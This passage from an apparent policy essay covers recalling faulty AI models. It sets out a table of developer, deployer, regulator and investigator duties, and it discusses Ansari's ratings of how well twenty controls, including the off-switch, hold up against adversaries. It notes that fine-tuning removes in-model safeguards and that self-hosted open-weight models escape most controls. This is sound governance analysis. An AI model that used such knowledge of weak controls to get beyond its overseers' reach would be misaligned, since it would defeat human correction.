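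These considerations suggest the following division of duties:

| | Before a fault appears | When evidence of a fault emerges | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publishes what would lead to each step, keeps an earlier version ready and rehearses emergency stops | Acts narrowly at once, then decides on wider steps and warns those affected | Checks every server and measures whether the behaviour has stopped |
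| Deployer | Plans how to work without the model | Stops risky uses and shares the sessions it holds | Confirms that it uses the corrected version and reports any recurrence |
| Regulator | Sets minimum standards for monitoring | Reviews the developer's decision and orders more if it is inadequate | Audits the checks and decides when restrictions end |
| Outside investigator | Tests the monitors and the emergency stops | Examines the cause and publishes any disagreement with the developer | Tests the corrected model before full use resumes |

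The companies' own proposals already include parts of this division. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them publicly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* would require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. In both plans, outside evaluators inform the decision but don't make it. That seems right for recalls too, because evaluators are not accountable to the public and many depend on developers for access.

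### Models beyond anyone's reach

All these steps require control of the computers that run the model. Ansari tested the twenty controls in his classification against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner). He rates thirteen controls as adequate against users of low skill, six against users of moderate skill and three against the most capable users.

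Deployers are the harder problem, because most controls work only if whoever runs the model leaves them on. Separate filters and account suspensions on the developer's own service still work after a model is fine-tuned, unlike controls inside the model. Against a state that hosts a model itself, seventeen of the twenty controls are inadequate, including the off-switch, and the other three give only partial protection. These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of his ratings of how ready each control is, but not his ratings of how well the controls work against adversaries. The main conclusion hardly depends on the exact numbers, because nobody can switch off a model on a computer they do not control.

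A developer cannot fully recall an open-weight model once it is released. If it finds a dangerous fault, it can take down the download page, publish a corrected version and warn the public, but it cannot delete existing copies or find out who has them. An implanted lead is easier to recall, because US rules require manufacturers to keep track of patients with certain high-risk implants, so a doctor can call them in.

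Companies that host open-weight models for other people offer a partial solution. Because they control their own servers, a regulator could order them to run probes, replace a faulty version and suspend customers, much as the original developer would with a closed model. OpenAI has proposed related security duties for hosting companies. But people could avoid monitoring by running the model at home, where, as Ansari notes, there is no shared system for watching it. As a fallback, he suggests controls on the specialised chips that run models, but these would do little about small models on ordinary computers.

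A developer that keeps a model's weights private can release the model on moderate evidence of safety and correct it later. Publishing the weights removes that option, so the developer needs stronger evidence before release, including tests of how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards.
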